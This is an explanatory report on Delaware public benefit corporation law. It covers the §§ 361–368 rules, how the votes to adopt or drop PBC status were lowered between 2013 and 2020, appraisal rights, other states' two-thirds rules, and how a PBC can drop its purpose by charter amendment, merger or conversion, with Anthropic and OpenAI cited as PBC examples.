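# Legal reversibility of public benefit corporation status under Delaware law

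## What a Delaware public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with the state, names a benefit to people other than its stockholders. Its directors must weigh that benefit alongside the stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has offered the form since August 2013. Companies that use it include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and the leading artificial intelligence developers OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

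A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is an ordinary Delaware corporation with a public purpose in its charter and some extra legal provisions. The board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock can together remove that purpose. While it remains, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over whether the directors honour it. Being an intended beneficiary does not give someone a right to vote or sue. The details of these rules depend on general corporate law, because it applies to PBCs as it does to other Delaware corporations, apart from the extra provisions.

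### How a Delaware corporation works

The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is a corporation's basic governing document. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102*, a law-school text on the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), treats it as a kind of contract in which the founders and first investors can decide, within the limits of the statute, how the company will govern itself and what its board may not do.

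Every charter must state the company's purpose. Under § 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code, a conventional corporation (one that is not a PBC) need only state that it will engage in any lawful act or activity. A corporation that states a more specific purpose can change it later, because § 242(a) gives corporations a general power to amend their charters and lists a change of purpose as an example.

Under Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the company's business and affairs or directs their management, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders do not run the business, according to Open Casebook, but they elect the directors and vote on certain large steps such as mergers and charter amendments. Votes normally attach to shares rather than people, so a holder with 51% of the votes can outvote all the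 others combined. A charter can also create classes of stock with extra votes or none. A charter amendment ordinarily needs approval from both the board and a majority of the outstanding stock. A conventional corporation can become a PBC the same way, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020).

A company can incorporate in Delaware and operate elsewhere, as Anthropic does from its head office in San Francisco. The law of the state of incorporation governs dealings between a company's directors and its stockholders, wherever its offices are. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* counted 2.28 million legal entities in the state at the end of 2025, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and nearly 70% of that year's US initial public offerings were by Delaware companies. Most of the 2.28 million entities are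 limited liability companies, but about 426,000 are corporations, the only type of entity that can be a PBC.

The Division attributes this popularity to a flexible statute, an experienced local bar, a filing office that can process most documents in as little as 30 minutes, and the Court of Chancery. The court, which is the most relevant of these to this report, is a specialist business court whose judges have written most of the modern American case law on corporations. Appeals from it go straight to the state's Supreme Court. The Division has an interest in promoting Delaware, since it brought in about $2.05 billion for the state's general fund in fiscal 2025, but companies do seem to agree with it. Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news outlet, reported that the number of entities grew by about 130,000 in 2025, despite some unease about the state's standing at the start of the year.

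### What directors of a conventional corporation owe

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide. Loyalty means, roughly, putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care means making decisions on adequate information. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and will not overturn a decision that has any rational business purpose.

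The best-known Delaware decision on how far directors can use that discretion to pursue something other than profit is *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (Chandler, 2010), a Court of Chancery case about the classified-advertising site craigslist. The site let people post nearly all advertisements free, charging only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Its two controlling stockholders, Newmark and Buckmaster, regarded it as a community service. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for the 28.4% stake of a third stockholder, who had wanted the site to earn more. Half of the money went to the seller and the rest to Newmark and Buckmaster. Three years later eBay launched a competing site in the United States.

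Newmark and Buckmaster, who were also craigslist's directors, asked eBay to sell its shares. When eBay refused, they took three steps on January 1, 2008:

- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which restricted eBay from buying more craigslist stock and made it hard for eBay to sell its own stake as a single block.
- They staggered the board's elections, so that eBay could no longer elect a director by its own votes.
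- They offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over existing ones. They accepted the offer themselves and eBay did not, which diluted eBay to 24.9%.

eBay sued. At trial the two directors defended the rights plan as protection for craigslist's public-service culture, which they feared eBay would end if it bought shares from their heirs. Chandler rejected the defence. Directors may raise wages, give to charity or foster a particular culture, and a court applying the business judgment rule will not second-guess a rational view that such things pay off eventually. But the pursuit of other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". Newmark and Buckmaster had set up a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, and so they had to promote the corporation's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has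 to mean at least that," Chandler wrote. The court struck down the rights plan and the share offer, and left the staggered board in place.

The decision is narrower than its most quoted line suggests. Chandler was reviewing a defensive measure, which Delaware courts uphold only if directors prove that they had a proper corporate purpose and responded to it reasonably. He found as fact that Newmark and Buckmaster had acted to punish eBay for competing and had brought up the culture afterwards. The ruling did not force craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Chandler accepted that the two could keep the site as it was for as long as they held a majority, and remarked that if they had been the only stockholders affected there would have been "no one to object". But they could not use the rights plan to bind whoever owned the company after their deaths. A conventional corporation can thus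 serve a public purpose in practice for many years, but the purpose depends on the people who hold the votes, and it is open to challenge once an outside investor has a stake and a reason to complain.

Directors of a conventional corporation are more constrained when the company is for sale. They must then act only to maximise short-term stockholder value, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's summary of the case law. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, he said, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

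### Why Delaware created the form

Jack Markell, then governor of Delaware, signed the law creating PBCs on July 17, 2013. He explained in *A New Kind of Corporation to Harness the Power of Private Enterprise* (Markell, 2013) that companies such as Etsy and Warby Parker felt constrained by a body of law that recognised "only one legitimate corporate purpose", maximising value for stockholders. His description of the law is starker than Chandler's craigslist ruling three years earlier, which left directors plenty of latitude in ordinary business. In Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's more exact account, directors already had some leeway for social responsibility but ultimately had to act to maximise the value of the enterprise, and the PBC statute lifted that requirement for companies that opted in.

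The craigslist case was only one cause, and the campaign for a new legal form began earlier. B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006 to certify socially responsible businesses, had come to see conventional corporate law as an obstacle to its work. By its own account in *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023), B Lab devised the benefit corporation statute. Maryland was the first state to pass it, in 2010. Delaware mattered more because investors were already used to its law. Markell called a Delaware statute critical for companies that would need venture capital, private equity or the public markets. The bill passed with no opposing votes after years of discussion with the bar and the Court of Chancery, according to Delaware News' *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013).

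### What § 362 requires

The rules for PBCs are in §§ 361 to 368 of the DGCL, the subchapter titled *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under § 361, a PBC is subject to the rest of the DGCL except where the subchapter imposes additional or different requirements. Boards, elections and charter amendments therefore work as they do in other Delaware corporations unless a special rule applies.

Under § 362(a), a PBC is a for-profit corporation that aims to create at least one public benefit and to run its business "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its managers must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefits named in its charter. The charter must identify at least one specific public benefit in its statement of purpose and state in its heading that the company is a PBC.

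Section 362(b) defines "public benefit" very broadly. Any good effect, or any lessening of a bad one, is enough if it reaches at least one group of people, organisations, communities or interests, but effects on stockholders as stockholders do not count. The section gives a non-exhaustive list of eleven kinds of effect, including artistic, religious, medical and technological ones. The statute sets no minimum size for the effect, and the subchapter does not provide for any official to judge whether the chosen benefit is worthwhile.

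Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to name a specific public benefit. Under the model legislation that B Lab describes as the main alternative, a benefit corporation instead pursues a general benefit to society and the environment. Markell argued that a named benefit would give directors, stockholders and courts guidance for holding a company to account. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo similarly think it is much easier to tell whether directors are addressing a named benefit than whether they are doing right by everyone the company affects.

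The statute sets no standard for how specific the public benefit must be. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise choosing a benefit narrower than a restatement of the general duty but broad enough to avoid repeated charter amendments. In their example, a company that wants schoolchildren to eat nutritious meals should name that aim in its charter and leave out its current method of supplying the meals. This is sensible drafting, but it also affects how easily the company can change direction. A board needs no stockholder vote for a change that stays within the charter's wording, so broader wording lets it change more on its own.

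Anthropic's purpose is near the broad end of the range. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, gives the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The 2021 charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to documents that Willison (2026) found, so the company has reworded its purpose at least once. Both versions satisfy the statute's very broad definition. A stockholder would find it far harder to show that directors had neglected a purpose this broad than a narrow one, such as feeding schoolchildren.

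The public benefit corporation (PBC) label exists to warn investors. In 2013, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* required every PBC to include "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation in its name. The legislature later made this optional, but a company that leaves the label out of its name must tell people it is a PBC before issuing stock to them, unless it is selling the stock in a registered public offering or already has securities registered under federal law. The label must still appear in the charter's heading, on any stock certificates, and in every notice of a stockholder meeting.

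### PBC status and B Corp certification

Readers often confuse a PBC with a "B Corp". B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation?* explains the distinction. A B Corp, or Certified B Corporation, is a business that has passed B Lab's assessment of its social and environmental performance. It can be a limited liability company or a cooperative as well as a corporation. PBC status comes from state law and the company's charter. A company doesn't have to pass a performance assessment to become a PBC. Afterwards, it reports on its own progress at least every two years, and only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

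Most states with such a law use the term "benefit corporation" rather than Delaware's "public benefit corporation", and in New York and California "public benefit corporation" can refer to quite different bodies, such as nonprofits, which adds to the confusion.

PBC status and B Lab certification overlap. B Lab requires a legal commitment to stakeholders as well as a good assessment, and according to its 2023 account, a corporation in a state that offers benefit corporation status had to adopt that status to qualify. That rule could not have applied in Delaware before the form existed, and Delaware News counted more than 70 certified firms already incorporated there when Markell signed the law. A PBC does not need certification from B Lab or anyone else, although § 366(c) allows its charter or bylaws to require it. If B Lab withdraws a company's certification, the company's charter and its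 directors' duties do not change. A corporation that drops its PBC status may lose its certification, but B Lab has no vote on the charter amendment and cannot block it.

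## How the vote to adopt or drop the status was lowered, 2013 to 2020

When Delaware introduced the PBC in August 2013, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become one. The legislature cut that to two-thirds in 2015 and to a majority on July 16, 2020. Leaving the status required two-thirds until that same day in 2020, when the requirement also fell to a majority. Until 2015, each class of stock also had to approve separately, including classes that normally had no vote.

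Section 363 of the DGCL set separate rules for entry, in which a conventional corporation becomes a PBC, and exit, in which a PBC gives up its benefit purpose. A company could do either by amending its charter or by merging with another company.

### The 2013 rules

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* created the PBC form and contained the original § 363. That section required the approval of 90% of the outstanding shares of each class, "whether voting or non-voting", for a charter amendment that added a benefit purpose or a merger in which stockholders would receive shares in a PBC or a similar entity. The requirement did not apply to a company that had not yet been paid for any stock, so founders could choose the form freely at the outset.

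The act required approval by two-thirds of each class of stock, again including non-voting shares, to drop the status. A PBC needed the same vote to reword or delete its benefit purpose, and to change or remove certain optional charter terms, such as a commitment to publish its benefit reports or obtain outside certification.

The exit rule for mergers was narrower. It applied only when a PBC's stockholders would receive shares in a corporation that was not a PBC and whose charter lacked the same benefit provisions. Under that wording, an all-cash merger needed no special vote, because the stockholders received no shares. The buyer would then own the whole company and could remove the benefit purpose itself. So even the strictest version of the exit rule did little to preserve a purpose once most stockholders wanted to sell.

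Adopting the status was harder than dropping it because the drafters were mainly thinking of stockholders in conventional corporations. According to *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020), an account of the changes by the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, the hurdles were meant to protect stockholders from a switch between two quite different sets of directors' duties.

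### The 2015 amendments

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 75* (2015) lowered the vote needed to adopt the status from 90% to two-thirds and left the vote needed to drop it at two-thirds. It also removed the requirement to count each class of stock separately in either vote. From August 1, 2015, either change needed approval from two-thirds of the "outstanding stock of the corporation entitled to vote thereon", according to the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), which reproduces § 363 as it stood until 2020.

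Exit therefore became easier in 2015 even though the required percentage stayed the same. *Amendments to the DGCL* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) accurately described the bill as loosening the restrictions on both becoming and ceasing to be a PBC. Holders of non-voting shares lost their vote under § 363, and a small class of voting stock could no longer block a proposal on its own unless the charter or another part of the DGCL gave it a separate vote.

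### The 2020 repeal

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) lowered the vote required to adopt or drop PBC status from two-thirds to a majority, according to its official synopsis. The bill did this by deleting the subsections of § 363 that had required two-thirds, and it doesn't contain a majority rule itself. The only sentence left in § 363 of the current Delaware Code bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC.

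Under § 361, the deletion meant that the DGCL's ordinary rules applied. Richards, Layton & Finger identifies these as § 242(b) for charter amendments and § 251, or another applicable merger provision, for mergers. By default, both sets of rules require approval by a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, plus any greater or additional vote that the charter requires.

As a result, the PBC subchapter does not state the vote required to drop the status, and changes to the general rules now apply to PBCs automatically unless the legislature makes an exception. The Delaware General Assembly revised § 242 again in June 2026 through *House Bill No. 353*, but that revision concerns routine amendments, such as stock splits and changes in the number of authorised shares, and did not restore a special vote for PBCs.

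The lower voting requirement took effect when the governor signed the bill on July 16, 2020. It also applied to existing PBCs, whose stockholders had no vote on the change. A company that adopted the status in 2016, when leaving required a two-thirds vote, could now leave with a majority vote unless its charter required more.

### What the thresholds mean for 100 million shares

Suppose a company has 100 million shares in a single class, each with one vote. Every version of the rule measures approval against all outstanding shares, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. The table shows how many shares are needed to approve a proposal and how many are enough to block it if their holders vote no or don't vote.

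| Period | Needed for entry | Can block entry | Needed for exit | Can block exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 to July 2015 | 90,000,000 | 10,000,001 | 66,666,667 | 33,333,334 |
| August 2015 to July 15, 2020 | 66,666,667 | 33,333,334 | 66,666,667 | 33,333,334 |
| Since July 16, 2020 | 50,000,001 | 50,000,000 | 50,000,001 | 50,000,000 |

Before July 16, 2020, a founder with 40 million shares could have stopped this company from dropping its purpose. Since then, the founder would have needed allies with another 10 million shares to do so.

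Because the thresholds are based on all outstanding shares, low turnout makes them harder to meet. If only 80 million of a company's 100 million shares are voted, a proposal to adopt the status fails under the 2013 rule even if every vote is in favor. Under the 2015 rule a proposal needs about 83% of the votes cast, and under today's rule it needs just over 62.5%. This matters most at listed companies with many small investors, some of whom never vote.

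Counting by class has an even larger effect. Suppose the same 100 million shares, all voting, consist of 80 million common shares held by founders and employees and 20 million preferred shares held by outside investors. Under the 2013 exit rule, the company needed two-thirds of each class, so the holders of 6,666,667 preferred shares, less than 7% of all shares, could block an exit. After the legislature ended the class count in 2015, blocking an exit took 33,333,334 shares, more than the entire preferred class. For a small class of investors who cared about the benefit purpose, the 2015 amendments therefore removed more blocking power than the 2020 repeal did.

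Counting votes by class had also made it very difficult to become a PBC. In 2013 and 2014, the holders of 2,000,001 preferred shares could have blocked this company's conversion even if the holders of the other 98% of shares had voted for it.

### Appraisal rights

Under the 2013 act, a stockholder of a conventional corporation who had not voted for it to become a PBC could ask the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of their shares, which the company then had to pay. These appraisal rights lasted until 2020 and applied whether the company became a PBC by merger or by amending its charter.

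In 2013, the Delaware General Assembly extended the appraisal procedures in § 262, which dealt with mergers, to charter amendments that made a company a PBC. Section 262 normally denied appraisal to holders of listed or widely held stock, but the act overrode that exception, so even investors who could sell their shares on an exchange were entitled to a court valuation.

The 2015 act restored the "market out" exception, which removed appraisal rights on entry for shares that were listed on a national exchange or had more than 2,000 holders of record. In a merger, stockholders kept those rights if they had to accept anything other than listed or widely held shares and cash for fractional shares.

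Most private companies got no help from this exception, and the lower vote requirement increased the amount they might owe. Suppose the company with 100 million shares is private and a court values each share at $20. Under the 2013 rule, a proposal could pass with at most 10 million shares opposed or unvoted, so the company could owe at most $200 million. Under the 2015 rule, it could pass with about 33.3 million shares opposed or unvoted, which raised the maximum to about $667 million, an amount the company might be unable to pay even though the vote was easier to win.

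The 2020 act repealed the special appraisal right. For mergers, the repeal applied only to agreements signed on or after the date of enactment, with an equivalent rule for certain mergers between a parent and its subsidiary. Appraisal remains available under the ordinary merger rules, and Richards, Layton & Finger expected it to arise in many mergers involving a PBC.

Stockholders never had a special appraisal right when their corporation dropped PBC status. The 2013 and 2015 versions of the statute both gave the right to a stockholder of a corporation "that is not a public benefit corporation", which excludes stockholders of a PBC about to drop the status. Two law firm publications suggest otherwise, but the statute doesn't support them. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020) describes the repeal of the right as covering conversions to PBC status "and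 vice versa", and Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) refers to appraisal for conversions "to or from" it. The synopsis of the 2020 bill, Micheletti's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), and a memorandum by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell on the CLS Blue Sky Blog mention appraisal only for adopting the status.

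A PBC stockholder who objected to a charter amendment removing the public benefit purpose could vote against it, but § 363 never entitled them to be bought out. If the company gave up PBC status through a merger, the stockholder might have appraisal rights under § 262, but because of the merger, not the loss of the purpose.

### The case for lowering the vote

The Delaware State Bar Association proposed the 2020 amendments, according to Micheletti, and the General Assembly passed them on June 23 of that year. The synopses of the 2015 and 2020 bills describe the changes to § 363 but don't give reasons for them. The fullest explanations come from law firms writing for their clients.

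Richards, Layton & Finger attributed the change to a few years of experience with PBCs and growing interest in corporate social responsibility, which led people to question whether the requirements were necessary. The DGCL generally lets companies choose the governance that suits them, and a mandatory supermajority fitted poorly with that approach.

The firms' most common argument is that appraisal rights kept private companies from becoming public benefit corporations. Richards, Layton & Finger wrote that few would risk having to pay dissenters in cash. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* reports that the right frequently deterred conversions. Wilson Sonsini pointed to the expense of appraisal litigation and to awards that a company might struggle to fund. The argument is plausible because a large minority could claim substantial sums,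 but none of the three firms gave figures for companies that had considered converting and decided against it.

Appraisal cannot be the whole explanation. Listed companies had been largely exempt from it since 2015, yet in July 2020 Wilson Sonsini knew of no listed Delaware corporation that had used the exception to become a PBC. Laureate Education was already a PBC when it went public in 2017. The two-thirds vote may have deterred listed companies, particularly when turnout was low, but their boards and investors may also not have wanted the status.

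Only Goodwin gives a specific reason for lowering the exit vote. It says some companies avoided the form because they feared the two-thirds requirement would deter investors who wanted freedom to sell or merge the business later. The evidence is mixed. Wilson Sonsini cited B Lab data showing at least $2.75 billion of investment in benefit corporations, so the form clearly had not deterred every investor. But the firm also observed that the vast majority of startups were still choosing to be conventional corporations.

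### The objection to an easier exit

The reasons for making entry easier do not by themselves justify making exit easier. The legislature could have repealed appraisal and lowered the entry vote while keeping the two-thirds vote for exit. That would have removed most of the obstacles the firms described and left existing purposes as well protected as before.

The objection to lowering the vote is that a promise is worth less when it is easier to withdraw. An employee who accepts lower pay to work for a company with a benefit purpose, or an investor who accepts a lower return, has reason to care how large a vote is needed to drop that purpose. Goodwin's argument about investors supports this objection. If the two-thirds rule discouraged some investors, it did so because it might one day have stopped them from doing what they wanted.

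Section 102(b)(4) of the DGCL allows a company's charter to require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action, and both Goodwin and Richards, Layton & Finger mention that higher charter votes still apply. A founder who wants a two-thirds or larger vote to drop the status can therefore write that requirement into the charter.

This answer works well for a new company whose founders want to bind it and have enough bargaining power to do so. It works less well for companies that became PBCs before July 2020 and relied on the statute, because they had to persuade their boards and stockholders to amend the charter to get the old protection back. Outsiders also learn less from the status now. Between 2015 and 2020 they could assume that an amendment removing the purpose needed at least two-thirds of the voting stock, but now they have to check each company's charter for the required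 vote.

Even under the old rule, holders of two-thirds of the voting stock could end a company's public benefit purpose over everyone else's objections. The 2020 act weakened a protection that had always depended on stockholders choosing to block such a change.

### The two-thirds vote in other states

Well over 30 states and the District of Columbia have some form of benefit corporation law, according to Penn State's *Benefit Corporations*, which divides these laws into a B Lab model and a Delaware model. States that follow the B Lab model typically require a "minimum status vote" to adopt or drop the status. According to Goodwin's account of the 2020 amendments, almost all states with such legislation require a two-thirds vote. The amendments left Delaware with an unusually lenient requirement, although the 90% vote it once required to adopt the status had been stricter than most.

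Arkansas's definition of the minimum status vote, reproduced by CounselStack, requires two-thirds of the votes of each class or series of stock, including those that normally have no vote under the company's own documents. A bill in the Maine Legislature uses nearly the same wording. This requirement is very close to Delaware's 2013 exit rule, so in the example with two classes, the holders of 6,666,667 preferred shares could still block an exit.

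New York also uses the term "minimum status vote." Under the New York State Senate's *Termination of benefit corporation status*, a company needs that vote to end its status by amending its charter, or to merge into a company that will not be a benefit corporation.

Vermont's statute requires two-thirds of all the votes that the outstanding shares could cast to end the status, and two-thirds of any class entitled to vote separately, unless the company's articles set a higher figure. The board must also tell stockholders, in the notice of the meeting, why it proposes to end the status and what the effect will be. Delaware's § 363 never required such an explanation. Vermont sets the same two-thirds vote for adopting the status. So does the Iowa Legislature's *Certain amendments and transactions*, which also requires two-thirds of any class entitled to vote separately.

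The Texas rule is closest to the one Delaware had between 2015 and 2020. To drop the status, a Texas PBC needs the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares entitled to vote, and votes are counted by class only where other provisions of Texas law require it (*Tex. Bus. Orgs. Code Section 21.954*, Public.Law).

A company that wants a two-thirds exit vote can therefore incorporate in a state that requires one, or incorporate in Delaware and put the requirement in its charter. The board and stockholders decide whether to keep a charter requirement, while the state legislature decides whether to keep a statutory one. Delaware's legislature relaxed its exit rule twice in seven years.

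## How a company drops or rewrites its benefit purpose today

A Delaware PBC can now drop its benefit purpose through the same process any Delaware corporation uses to amend its charter. The board proposes the change, the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock approve it, and the company files a certificate with the state. This can take as little as a day if one person holds most of the votes. The company can also give up PBC status through a merger, a conversion or a sale of its business, usually with the same majority. Or it can keep the status and reword the purpose so broadly that it rules out very little.

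### Amending the charter

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out four steps:

1. The board adopts a resolution that contains the proposed amendment and declares it advisable. The resolution either calls a special meeting of stockholders or puts the amendment before the next annual meeting.
2. The company sends notice of the meeting, normally with the full amendment or a brief summary of it.
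3. The stockholders vote. Holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must be in favour. If any class has a separate vote, a majority of that class must also approve.
4. The company files a certificate with the Secretary of State, and the amendment takes effect.

To end its PBC status, a company has to amend its charter to delete the named benefit from the statement of purpose and the words "public benefit corporation" from the heading.

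Under § 242(c), the board's resolution proposing the amendment may reserve a right for the board to abandon it at any time before the filing takes effect, even after the stockholders have approved it.

A company that has not yet received payment for any stock has no stockholders to vote on a change. Under § 241, a majority of its directors can amend the charter. If it has no directors yet, a majority of its incorporators can do so.

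The board can also change the company's name without a stockholder vote, unless the charter expressly requires one. It could therefore remove "PBC" from the name by itself, but the company would still be a PBC with the same benefit purpose.

### Why stockholders cannot start the process

Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* compares the charter to a constitution that the board and the stockholders can amend only together. The board must initiate every amendment, so even a stockholder with 90% of the votes cannot force one through against the board's will. Some companies' charters or bylaws let stockholders call a special meeting, as § 211(d) permits, but the meeting cannot adopt an amendment that the board has not proposed.

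By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can adopt the board's resolution. On a five-member board, two directors could therefore adopt it at a meeting that only three attended. The board itself must decide, because § 141(c) does not let a committee recommend a charter amendment to stockholders. The directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing.

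A majority stockholder who meets resistance can usually replace the directors. Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in board elections remove any director, with or without cause. There are three main exceptions:

- If the board has staggered terms, stockholders can remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.
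- If the company uses cumulative voting, which lets stockholders concentrate their votes on one candidate, a large enough minority can protect a director it could have elected.
- If a particular class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

The board's veto over an exit is therefore strongest where one of these exceptions applies. Otherwise, the veto mostly just delays an exit, since a majority holder can elect directors who will propose the amendment.

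### Approval without a meeting

Stockholders can approve the amendment without a meeting by signing written consents under § 228, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, unless the charter forbids it. The consents must represent at least the number of votes that would be needed at a meeting where every share voted. For a charter amendment, that is a majority of the outstanding stock, so one holder with 51% can approve it alone.

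Section 228(a) allows the action "without prior notice and without a vote", so the company need not tell the other stockholders beforehand. It only has to give prompt notice afterwards to those who did not consent and would have been entitled to notice of a meeting.

The timing rules add little delay. Because the board must act first, the record date for deciding who may consent is the day the board adopts its resolution, unless the board chooses another date. Stockholders can sign in advance and have their consent take effect up to 60 days later. The company must receive enough consents within 60 days of receiving the first one.

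Approval depends on the share of votes, which can differ greatly from the share of ownership. Under Section 212(a), when some shares carry more votes than others, a majority of the stock means a majority of the votes. If a founder holds 20 million shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 80 million shares with one vote each, the founder owns a fifth of the company but has about 71% of the votes, enough to approve an exit alone.

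### Whether a class of stock gets its own vote

A small class of stock can block an amendment if § 242(b)(2) gives it a separate vote. The class gets that vote, even if its shares normally have none, when an amendment would change the number of authorised shares in the class, change their par value (a nominal amount stated in the charter), or adversely alter the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights". If the amendment harms only one series within the class, only that series gets the separate vote.

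Deleting a benefit purpose does not affect the number of shares or their par value. The dispute would be over the last category, which the Delaware Supreme Court interpreted in January 2024 in a case involving Fox Corporation and Snap.

Fox and Snap amended their charters in 2022 to protect their officers from damages for breaching the duty of care, as a new Delaware law allowed. Holders of their non-voting Class A stock sued, arguing that the companies should have held a separate class vote (Chief Justice Seitz, 2024). They said the amendments took away their power to sue officers for damages (Justia, *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*). The Court of Chancery rejected the claim because that power was not a class-based power stated in the charters. The Supreme Court affirmed (McCarter & English, *Attributable vs. Incidental Rights*).

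Under the decision, removing a benefit purpose is unlikely to require a class vote. Stockholders would lose the directors' duty to weigh the benefit, and those with enough stock would lose the right to sue over that duty. Neither ordinarily belongs to a particular class. The purpose appears in the charter as a term of the whole company, and the ownership test for a suit is based on the company's outstanding shares, regardless of class. That right to sue looks very much like the right to sue officers that the Class A holders lost.

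A class of stockholders would probably not get a separate class vote just because it bought its shares for the company's benefit purpose and would suffer most from losing it. The Class A holders in the Fox and Snap case had also lost something real, but they failed because they could not point to a right that the charter gave to their class. That decision did not concern a PBC, so a court could still distinguish it, but the argument for doing so seems weak.

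If the charter gives a class a special right connected to the purpose, such as the right to elect a director who oversees it, an amendment that removes that right along with the purpose needs the class's approval. Without such a term, § 242(b)(2) does not require the class-by-class vote that Delaware abolished for PBC exits in 2015.

### Leaving by merger, conversion or sale

The other ways to drop a benefit purpose also require the board's participation and, generally, approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. They differ mainly in what happens to the company and in whether dissenting stockholders can demand cash for their shares. The table gives the default rules, which a charter can make stricter.

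| Route | Stockholder vote | Effect on the benefit purpose | Appraisal rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment (§ 242) | Majority of outstanding voting stock | The company deletes or rewrites it | No |
| Merger (§ 251) | Majority of outstanding voting stock, with exceptions | The surviving company's charter may omit it | Often |
| Conversion (§ 266) | Majority of outstanding voting stock | The new entity's documents may omit it | Often |
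| Sale of substantially all assets (§ 271) | Majority of outstanding voting stock | The seller keeps it, but the buyer need not adopt it | No |

The appraisal column follows § 262(b), which the legal database Casemine reproduces. That section provides appraisal rights for most mergers and conversions but not for charter amendments or sales of assets, so a majority that wants to avoid paying dissenters has a reason to amend the charter directly.

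#### Merger

In a merger, each company's board approves a merger agreement and declares it advisable. Under § 251, in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, the company must then give every stockholder, including those who cannot vote, at least 20 days' notice of the meeting to vote on the agreement. The agreement can replace the surviving company's entire charter, so a PBC could adopt a conventional charter by merging with a newly created shell company.

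A merger can also get around a class vote. Section 251 requires a majority of the stock entitled to vote but has no equivalent of the class vote in § 242(b)(2). A class that could block an amendment might therefore be unable to block a merger with the same result, unless its charter rights also cover mergers.

In an all-cash sale, the seller's stockholders may vote without seeing the future charter. Section 268 allows their board to approve a merger agreement that has no provision about that charter, and the buyer's side can write it later. The stockholders are then voting on the price, although their approval may in practice end the benefit purpose.

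Some mergers need no stockholder vote, but most of these exceptions do little to help a company drop its benefit purpose. Section 251(f) exempts a surviving company that issues only a limited amount of new stock, if its charter does not change at all. Section 251(g) lets a company create a holding company above itself without a vote, but the holding company must have the same charter apart from details such as its name. In both cases, the stockholders who get no vote still own stock in a company with the benefit purpose.

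A tender offer, in which a buyer offers to purchase stock directly from its holders, is more useful because § 251(h) lets the buyer of a listed or widely held company skip the stockholder meeting if it ends up with at least the percentage of stock needed to approve the merger. Stockholders in effect vote by selling their shares to the buyer. Under § 267, a parent such as a partnership or a limited liability company can also merge with a corporation without a stockholder vote if it already owns at least 90% of each class of the corporation's voting stock.

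#### Conversion

Section 266 lets a Delaware corporation convert to a limited liability company, a partnership, a trust or a corporation of another state. The board must approve and recommend the conversion, the company must give all stockholders 20 days' notice, and a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve. If the new entity is a partnership, anyone who will become a general partner must also agree.

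After a conversion, Delaware treats the business as the same entity, with the same property, debts and liabilities, so its existing obligations remain. But the company is no longer a Delaware corporation, so the PBC subchapter stops applying. A company that moves to another state can adopt that state's version of the PBC form, if it has one, or become a conventional corporation. In a limited liability company, the operating agreement may define the managers' duties and need not mention a public benefit.

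A PBC that has tried to make its status harder to drop should check that its charter covers conversions. For corporations formed before August 1, 2022, § 266(k) treats a charter restriction on mergers as a restriction on conversions too, unless the charter provides otherwise. If a corporation was formed on or after that date, its charter must mention conversions expressly to restrict them.

#### Sale of assets

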